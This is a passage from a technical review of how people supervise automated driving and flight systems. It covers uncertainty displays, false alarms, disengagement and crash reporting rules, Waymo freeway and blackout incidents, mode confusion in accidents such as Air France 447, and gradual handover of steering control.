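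The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no display. Adding the path to the boxes removed most of this gain, perhaps because the windscreen became too crowded. The path alone raised trust by about 16 points and the combination by about 21; the average rating across all drivers was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so the displays with a path raised trust in a car that had just failed. Without a clear rise in takeovers, this added trust looks more like a hazard than a benefit.

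The displays had no significant direct effect on takeovers, but with only 12 drivers per group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect statistical link, in which the displays raised awareness and greater awareness went with more takeovers. They think this is probably how such displays help. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over, and those who had just avoided a crash may have remembered being more alert. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings.

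### Scripted and real uncertainty

In all these simulator studies, the experimenters controlled both the signal and the danger. Kunze and colleagues calculated the displayed heart rate from the fog, and the failure came after 40 seconds at the highest reading. Krüger and colleagues simulated the sensor uncertainty. Wang and colleagues recorded the drives in advance and removed the boxes or redrew the path for each failure. A missing box therefore always meant that the car had missed a hazard. A real detection system may lose an object for a moment and find it again, so drivers would see many harmless gaps.

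None of these driving experiments used a trained network's own uncertainty score, with its false alarms and misses. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues connected such a score to handover requests in a simulated car, but they measured safe runs rather than drivers' reactions. The people who supervised robots with ThriftyDAgger relied on real networks' scores, but they received requests for help and did not have to interpret a changing score themselves.

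The difference matters because a low reading also affects behaviour. Helldin and colleagues' drivers looked away for longer when they had the display. If a network is confidently wrong, its display will encourage the driver to look away at the worst time. Let d be the share of failures for which the display gives a high reading. Let a₀ be the driver's chance of catching a failure without a display, and let a_high and a_low be the chances at high and low readings. The display helps only if

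d × a_high + (1 − d) × a_low > a₀

Suppose a driver catches 60% of failures without a display, 80% when a display reads high and 40% when it reads low. The display then helps only if it reads high before more than half of the failures. In simulated sunshine, SelfOracle detected 57% of failures and the ensemble detected 95%, so the driver would catch 63% with SelfOracle and 78% with the ensemble. A perfect scripted display would raise the figure to 80%, so tests with such displays could greatly overstate the benefit of a weak monitor.

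### What false alarms do to reliance

That calculation assumes that drivers keep taking high readings seriously. *Driver distraction during vehicle automation* describes a simulator study in which the automation became uncertain seven times during the drive. The car ahead braked and caused a critical situation in only two of those cases, so the other five warnings were harmless. The study varied how much fog covered the drivers' view during automation, not the number of harmless warnings, so it cannot show how those warnings affected reliance.

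Five harmless warnings out of seven is also a mild test, because false alarms can outnumber real ones by much more when failures are rare. Kunze and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms that are usually false, but their experiment included only one takeover request, which was genuine.

Tesla drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter described warnings they had received on real roads, rather than in a simulator. Some were told to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it. One driver on an empty freeway at night was told to take over immediately and could see no reason to. Another took control for about 30 seconds after an unexplained warning, then switched the system back on at the next corner. Drivers learn nothing about the car's limits from such warnings, because they cannot connect them with anything on the road.

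Sudden braking for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking, had a stronger effect. The driver whose car slowed to about 40 mph on the interstate did not use the system for roughly a month. Another used it only when no other cars were around. Both reduced their exposure to the system's failures but also gave up any benefit from it. These accounts concern false braking more than false alarms, and they come from people who chose to use the system less. Neither the interviews nor the simulator studies measured how many false alarms it takes before drivers who keep using a system respond more slowly to a real alarm.

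## Records from vehicles in service

Service records can help show how often a controller reaches its limits, which interviews with drivers cannot. They cover far more driving than any experiment and include unplanned failures. However, they mostly contain what companies must report, so a change in the reporting rules can make a controller look better or worse even if the controller itself has not changed.

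### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report each year how far they had driven and why the automation had disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, gives the legal definition. A disengagement counted if a failure of the technology was detected or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The test driver judged on the spot whether safety required a takeover, and the company judged again when it wrote its report.

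A company's reported disengagement rate depends on its test routes and its instructions to drivers, as well as on its controller. Suppose two companies have equally good controllers, each of which needs a driver to take over once in 10,000 miles. If one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so nine more times in that distance, its reported rate will be ten times as high as the other's. Harder test routes would also raise the rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles warned in its announcement of the latest reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to criticise Nuro, whose disengagement rate was higher in 2025 than in 2024. Comparing a company with its own past is fairer, but its routes and instructions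 may have changed too.

The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The previous year's total was 4,498,066, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Driverless testing, with nobody on board to take over, grew from 552,895 miles to 4.192 million, nearly half the latest total. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and September 2025, most of which probably fell outside the reports.

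*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) attributes disengagements of automated vehicles mainly to technical limits in recognising the surroundings and making decisions under uncertainty. A stated cause helps a driver only if it is something the driver can watch for, such as roadworks. "Failed to recognise an object" does not help because it doesn't specify a place or condition.

Some causes are hard to anticipate. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. According to the Assembly paper, a diagnostic function could flag a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. In effect, a false alarm switched off the automation, and the shutdown caused the danger.

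### What California counts now

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report:

- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from driving reliably
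- immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it
- hard braking during tests, if the car slows by at least 3 m/s at more than 5 m/s² on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher
- total mileage, for deployed vehicles as well as test vehicles.

The braking rule is an improvement because a measured threshold leaves little to judgement. The rule on system failures may exclude valuable records. If a network misreads a scene with high confidence and the test driver corrects it, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was just being cautious. The old reports included both silent failures like this and needless takeovers without separating them, and the new ones could omit some of each.

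### When the person being overruled is human

Hans and Adamy's own data come from cars in which a safety driver could overrule a person driving remotely. Twenty-five trainees at Vay, the company where Hans works, drove the cars around Las Vegas from a remote control station, covering 14,292 km. The study counted only interventions for which the remote driver was responsible, 183 in all, or about one every 78 km.

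In 69 cases, the remote driver was too impatient with other road users or obstacles, or too slow to respond to them. In 41 the car was about to leave its lane, in 35 the driver braked too late for a sign or signal, and in 14 the driver misjudged a light that was turning red. Drivers with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of the late-braking cases, and in 25 of those the driver had seen the sign or light and called it out. The safety driver therefore knew that the remote driver had recognised it, but still had to guess whether the car would stop. Someone supervising a neural network usually has even less information about what the system will do.

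Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km and then levelled off. The most common form of late braking happened once every 165 km at first and once every 1,270 km after the trainee drivers had passed 200 km. The trainees were learning from their own mistakes during service, which a network with fixed parameters cannot do. Part of the fall may be due to a change in the group, since only 16 of the 25 trainees contributed data beyond 500 km. The safety drivers may also have become more relaxed about trainees they knew.

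The researchers classified the interventions from video but could not tell whether each one had been necessary. The same difficulty arises when a driver overrules a car.

### The 30-second rule

Crash reports avoid that problem because they record crashes that happened. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers crashes on public roads in which driver assistance or automated driving was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts.

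Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and many that only damage property.

If the rule covered only systems active at impact, and not those active in the 30 seconds before it, a last-second disengagement would remove a crash from the count. Suppose a car steers towards a barrier at 110 km/h, and the driver switches off the automation by grabbing the wheel one second before impact. The crash would then be classified as manual driving. Pony.ai's automation was also already off when its car hit the sign.

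Thirty seconds is longer than most takeover times, though the drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator took even longer to steer stably again. The rule includes crashes that a driver caused well after taking over, and it does not assign blame. Reporting depends on the company finding out about the crash and describing it correctly. NHTSA's data page notes that companies have classified driver assistance as automated driving and automated driving as driver assistance.

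*Supporting Statements Part A* (NHTSA, 2026), a request to continue collecting the reports for three more years, calls them a primary source of information about possible defects. An investigation that NHTSA opened on 21 September shows how the agency uses them. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices that owners fit to their own cars. The devices run openpilot, which is open-source driver-assistance software. In all five crashes, the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others.

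NHTSA learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police. It has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that the system may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. If the investigation confirms this, the failures were silent and the drivers did not correct them in time. At this stage, NHTSA has not found a defect.

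Two other fatal crashes show how little a public report may reveal. In October 2025, other vehicles hit two Tesla Model 3s that had stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, killing the Tesla drivers. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. The reports list driver assistance as verified engaged and the car's speed as zero. Tesla redacted the account of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

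The automation may have braked for something that was not there or stopped because the driver did not respond, or the driver may have stopped the car. These explanations imply different faults, or no fault in the automation, and no one can tell from the public reports which is correct. Stopping on a freeway can be deadly even when it is meant as a safe fallback.

### Freeway closures

A failure can also be serious without causing a crash. On 5 November 2026, Waymo cars entered the construction closure on US Route 101. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"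 warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

In *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, Walford (2026) traces the incidents behind the June recall of 3,871 driving systems. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs six times in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area, driving between the cones. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and resumed them in late July with updated software.

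Construction zones were a foreseeable limit, and Waymo had worked on them specifically, but this did not prevent the May incidents. According to the recall filing, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better detector would help only with the first problem.

None of the November incidents had to appear in the main statistics. They involved no collision, so the federal order did not require a report. The cars had no test driver to take over, and driving through a closure is not an immobilization.

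### Many cars needing help at once

Driverless taxis also hand over decisions to remote staff. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the reply. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog.

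In a later filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

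People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent up to 53 minutes on hold. Under California's new definition, only the retrievals could count as immobilizations, so a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove on would not be counted.

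The size of the remote staff helps explain why a backlog can form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February, or one for every 43. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, 50 of the 70 assistants are then busy. If 800 cars in one city start sending four requests an hour, total requests rise to 90 a minute, but the staff can answer only 70. After ten minutes, about 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost three minutes to reach an assistant. Staffing for the average workload does not account for such a surge, because it assumes that cars need help at different times.

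Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. Operational and software failures are hard to separate here because the cars' rule for requesting help determined the load on human operators. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

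Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This reduces the load by removing some human checks, so its effect on safety depends on how many of those checks were catching mistakes. Waymo concedes in its filing that without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain whether the assistance was necessary. Since July, California has also required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, but that rule doesn't limit how long a car may wait for advice.

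### What the records leave out

Companies decide much of what outsiders can see. Waymo claimed confidentiality for the number of stops during the power cut, then released it three weeks later. The federal order allows companies to request confidentiality for the three fields that Tesla redacted. One of these fields records whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Outsiders would need that information to check whether a maker's declared limits match the places where its controller fails.

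The gaps are easier to see if we sort driving situations by whether a person took over and whether the controller would have coped.

| | Controller would have failed | Controller would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Person took over | In the old disengagement reports | In the same reports, usually indistinguishable |
| Nobody took over | In crash reports, if the result was serious enough | No record |

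The empty cell represents almost all driving, including every difficult situation that the controller handled correctly without an alarm. Without a count of those situations, nobody can calculate a failure rate for any particular kind. If Waymo's cars had encountered 300 freeway closures since July and entered three, they would have failed at 1% of them. If they had encountered 300,000, the rate would be one in 100,000. California's new mileage figures don't include the number of closures the cars passed, so they can't be used to tell which rate is closer.

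## Accident reports, abrupt disengagement and mode confusion

Service records rarely show what a driver believed the car was doing. Accident investigators can get a better idea because they combine recorder data with voice recordings, interviews and phone records. In some accidents they have reconstructed, the automation worked as designed but was not in the mode its operator thought it was in.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls, which target it works towards and what the operator's inputs do:

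response = f(operator's input, situation, mode)

The same button or stick movement can have different results in different modes. Mode confusion means acting, or failing to act, because of a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain why the problem grew with automation. Researchers first described mode errors in devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. An aircraft's automation can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to prevent an unsafe speed, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

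A mode change can also be a side effect of another action. In 1990, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Bangalore selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection also activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the automation holds the speed by adjusting pitch. The crew discovered this ten seconds before the aircraft crashed short of the runway, too late to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change.

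Some mode changes are visible but easy to misread. In one type of cockpit, pilots used the same window to enter either a descent rate or a descent angle, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 660 feet a minute. A pilot who wanted that angle but was in descent-rate mode would descend at 2,500 feet a minute, almost four times as fast.

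One automated function can also switch off while another stays on. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Suppose a tug at the wheel cancels the steering in such a car but not the speed control. On a straight road the car still feels automated, and the driver may not notice the change until the next bend. If the car continues straight at 110 km/h into a bend of 1 km radius, it is a metre off course after 1.5 seconds.

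### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots one at a time on a simulated flight from Los Angeles. Fourteen had experience on the Boeing 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots found questions about how the modes behaved much harder.

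| Task | Pilots who got it fully right |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| Predict both mode indications during the takeoff run | 5 of 20 |
| Recall the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode | 3 of 20 |

In the first task, the automation controlled the throttles. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulled the throttles back without also switching off the automation, it would push them forward again. Sixteen pilots did not switch it off, and only three of them remembered this step when the researchers prompted them. One of the four who switched it off was following standard procedure and did not know the reason for the step.

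The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the corresponding symbols had disappeared from the main display, even though they were looking directly at it. A missing symbol is hard to notice, especially when the aircraft's motion doesn't change.

Much of the study consisted of asking pilots what they would do, so it cannot show how often they would make these mistakes in a real emergency. But it shows that experienced professionals can operate automation well every day without knowing how it behaves in unusual situations. Sarter and Woods blame incomplete training and displays that show too little of what the automation is doing. They recommend fewer and simpler modes, practice in applying knowledge of the modes in flight, and signals that pilots can hear or feel, because their eyes are often busy.

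### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the accident in detail.

The aircraft had no learned controller. Its flight control computers compared three measurements of airspeed and normally used the middle one. If one measurement deviated too far, they rejected it. If the remaining two then disagreed too much, or if the speed in use fell by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers changed the control law, the rules that turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

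In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate 2, the law that took over on Flight 447, lacks this protection and leaves pilots with only a stall warning. The aircraft feels different in roll, because the stick now controls the roll surfaces directly, but its response in pitch hardly changes, so pilots cannot easily feel that they have lost the protection.

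The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The recorders recorded what happened next.

| Time after autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnect, the control law changes, and one copilot takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
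| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again, but the aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying increases thrust to maximum and raises the nose |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew got no clear message about it. The display listed the consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, and the copilots had to work out the cause. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

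One mode change may have made the pilot's error worse. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display, shows pilots how to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings differed and returned automatically when two readings matched, but in a different mode, which neither copilot mentioned. Before the failure, they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute and directed the pilot to raise the nose slightly, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

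The stall warning was misleading too. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying then raised the nose, and the warning stopped.

The BEA established the control inputs, warnings and mode changes from recordings. It concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the speed probes briefly. Its account of the pilot's reasoning is more tentative. He may have followed the crossbars, or believed that the aircraft could not stall. He may also have mistaken the vibration of the stall for a sign of flying too fast, which would explain why he reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He could have heard his colleague mention alternate law, so any confusion about the mode may have come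 from not understanding the term rather than from not being told.

Other crews managed this difficult handover. The BEA studied 13 cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every aircraft stayed within its safe flight limits. Nine of the crews had stall warnings, and none appears to have carried out the official procedure for unreliable airspeed. Most kept the aircraft near its cruising attitude or descended. In a simulation of Flight 447 with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, and its pitch and altitude changed only slightly.

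Thirteen successes offer limited reassurance, because even in a random sample they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20%, and the investigators could study only cases with enough data. Neither copilot on Flight 447 had trained in the air to fly manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there.

Engineers had specified exactly when this automation would disengage and which protections would be lost with it. But that specification did not help two surprised pilots at night work out which limit the aircraft had reached, what still worked or what to do first. An explicit operating envelope makes it possible to prepare people for a handover, but someone still has to design the signals and the training.

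### Crashes in which the automation stayed on

Road crash investigators have also found drivers who misjudged what their automation was doing. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concerns a Tesla Model X that left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The car hit an impact-absorbing crash attenuator at the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

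Autopilot was on throughout. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the investigation, the system lost track of the lane lines and began to follow lines leading into the gore, the triangular area between diverging lanes. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected a line on the right with high confidence. By then the car was near the centre of the gore, between its two boundary lines. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, and the driver did not brake or steer.

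The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond. The car's data establish where it steered and that he did not intervene. Phone records support the further inference that he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that he had corrected a similar swerve towards the same place days earlier, and had told relatives that it had happened several times. Knowing about this limit could not help him if he was not watching when the car reached that place again.

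Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. The cars hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact. The safety issues it identified included weaknesses in how the cars monitored their drivers and in Ford's implementation of the system, as well as alcohol-impaired driving.

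The automation stayed in the same mode in these three crashes, so the drivers did not face an abrupt disengagement or a car that stopped steering but kept its speed. An alert that sounded only when the automation switched off would not have sounded in any of them.

### Giving up control in steps

When automation detects a problem, it can degrade gracefully, giving up capability in announced steps rather than all at once. A car can slow down, stop changing lanes but keep steering, share the steering with the driver, hand over one function at a time, or come to a safe stop.

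Slowing down is the simplest of these and gives everyone more time. A car that has slowed from 130 to 80 km/h takes nine seconds instead of five and a half to reach a load 200 metres ahead, and it can stop in about 50 metres instead of 130. The driver also doesn't need to understand a new mode to benefit. But slowing sharply on a fast road or stopping in a live lane risks a collision from behind.

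Keeping part of a function after the automation disconnects does not always help. When automatic thrust control disconnects on an A330, the engines normally stay at their last setting until a pilot changes it. This avoids a sudden loss of power, but that setting may be wrong for what comes next. On Flight 447, the crew had just chosen to fly more slowly, so the engines were at 84% of their reference speed, while level flight required 95%. In five of the 13 similar cases, the thrust stayed at its last setting for more than a minute.

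In haptic shared control, driver and automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and each can feel or measure what the other is doing. A gradual transfer can be written as

total steering force = driver's force + λ × automation's force

where λ falls from 1 to 0 during the transfer. With an immediate transfer, called traded control, λ drops to 0 in one step.

Suppose a car is steering against a crosswind that would otherwise accelerate it sideways at 0.5 m/s². If the automation disengages abruptly and the driver does nothing, the car drifts a metre in two seconds. If the automation instead reduces its correction steadily to zero over five seconds, the same drift takes almost four seconds. The driver gains nearly two seconds and can feel the wheel going slack, but still has to take over.

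### Testing gradual transfers

In a driving simulator study, *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control*, Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) compared haptic shared control with an immediate transfer. Earlier research had found that drivers need time to steady the car after they take over, and the team suspected that the abrupt switch was partly to blame. A published version of the work, *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, describes 30 participants who each drove once with each method and took over ten times per drive. Shared control was also meant to help drivers change lanes, so the speed of the transfer may not be the only cause of any difference between the methods.

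Repeated takeovers make it easier to compare how the same person responds to different methods, but they also give drivers a lot of practice, which is known to speed up takeovers. A driver whose car hands over control once a year may respond quite differently to a wheel that pushes back.

*Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode* addresses the unstable steering that can follow a handover even when drivers are already watching the road. It adds a mode of shared steering between automated and manual driving, and its simulator experiments support the idea that this reduces the instability. The physical difficulty of taking over the wheel is therefore a separate problem from inattention, and a smoother transfer solves only the physical difficulty.

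Shared steering has a more serious weakness when the handover happens because the automation is wrong. If a network has misclassified a gore as a lane, the automation steers the car towards the barrier, and a gradual transfer keeps it doing so for longer. The driver must notice the error and overcome the force on the wheel. A gradual transfer therefore suits a planned exit from a motorway better than a perception failure, unless the car can switch to guidance from a source that there is reason to trust.

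Even specialists in shared steering treat the choice as unsettled. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents it as a debate that the three researchers have developed with students over ten years. Two of them also worked on the 2019 experiment.

### More steps, more modes

One objection to graceful degradation is that every intermediate state is another mode for the driver to confuse. A car with four functions that can each be on or off has 16 combinations. If a driver misses 5% of announcements, a single switch to manual carries a 5% chance of a missed change. Four separate steps carry an 18.5% chance of at least one.

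The A330 illustrates the problem because its control laws already degrade in steps. Several versions of alternate law lie between normal law and direct law, which has no protections. The alternate law message indicates that protections are lost, although some remain, and the BEA found no explicit indication of which version is active. The crew of Flight 447 faced this stepwise degradation as well as an abrupt autopilot disconnection.

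Designers can reduce the confusion by having the functions switch off in a fixed order. Four functions then produce only five states, including fully automated and fully manual. Missing one step is also less serious than missing a complete disengagement, provided that the driver notices the next step. The driver will probably do so if the misses are independent, but one who is asleep or absorbed in a phone may miss all four.

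The signals matter as much as the number of steps. A driver learns more from an announcement such as "steering off, speed control still on" than from the name of a mode. Functions should also not turn back on without an announcement. BEA questioned whether the flight director's crossbars should reappear automatically after vanishing, since their return makes them look trustworthy. These design rules are sensible, but van Dintel and colleagues compared only two methods of transfer, so their results cannot establish how many steps drivers can follow.

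### Getting worse without changing mode

All of these remedies require an event that the system can announce. On the A330, the event was a disagreement between speed measurements, which the computers could check against a fixed rule. A learned controller can get worse without any such event. As the light fades or the lane markings wear away, its steering can go from good to dangerous while the same network keeps running and the display shows the same icon, which indicates that the system is on but not how well it is driving.

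Engineers can use a runtime monitor to restrict a learned controller in steps, as Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues did with their simulated car. But the monitor's score varies continuously, so a car near a threshold could switch back and forth every few seconds. A designer can prevent this by requiring a higher score to restore a function than to remove it. For example, if the car slows when agreement among sampled versions of its network falls below 70%, it might speed up again only above 80%. The driver then sees fewer changes, though the car may stay slow for longer than necessary.

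Steps created in this way are subject to the monitor's mistakes. A false alarm causes an unnecessary change of mode, and when the system is confident but wrong, the mode doesn't change when it should. In Mountain View, the system's confidence in the right-hand line was high when the car was already in the gore. Drivers who have learned to expect a clear warning before every problem may also assume that nothing is wrong when they don't get one.

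Permanent shared steering would need no handover trigger, because the driver would never fully give up control. But it would remove much of the reason for automating the drive, and Pipkorn's test-track results suggest that drivers with their hands on the wheel do not necessarily steer earlier.
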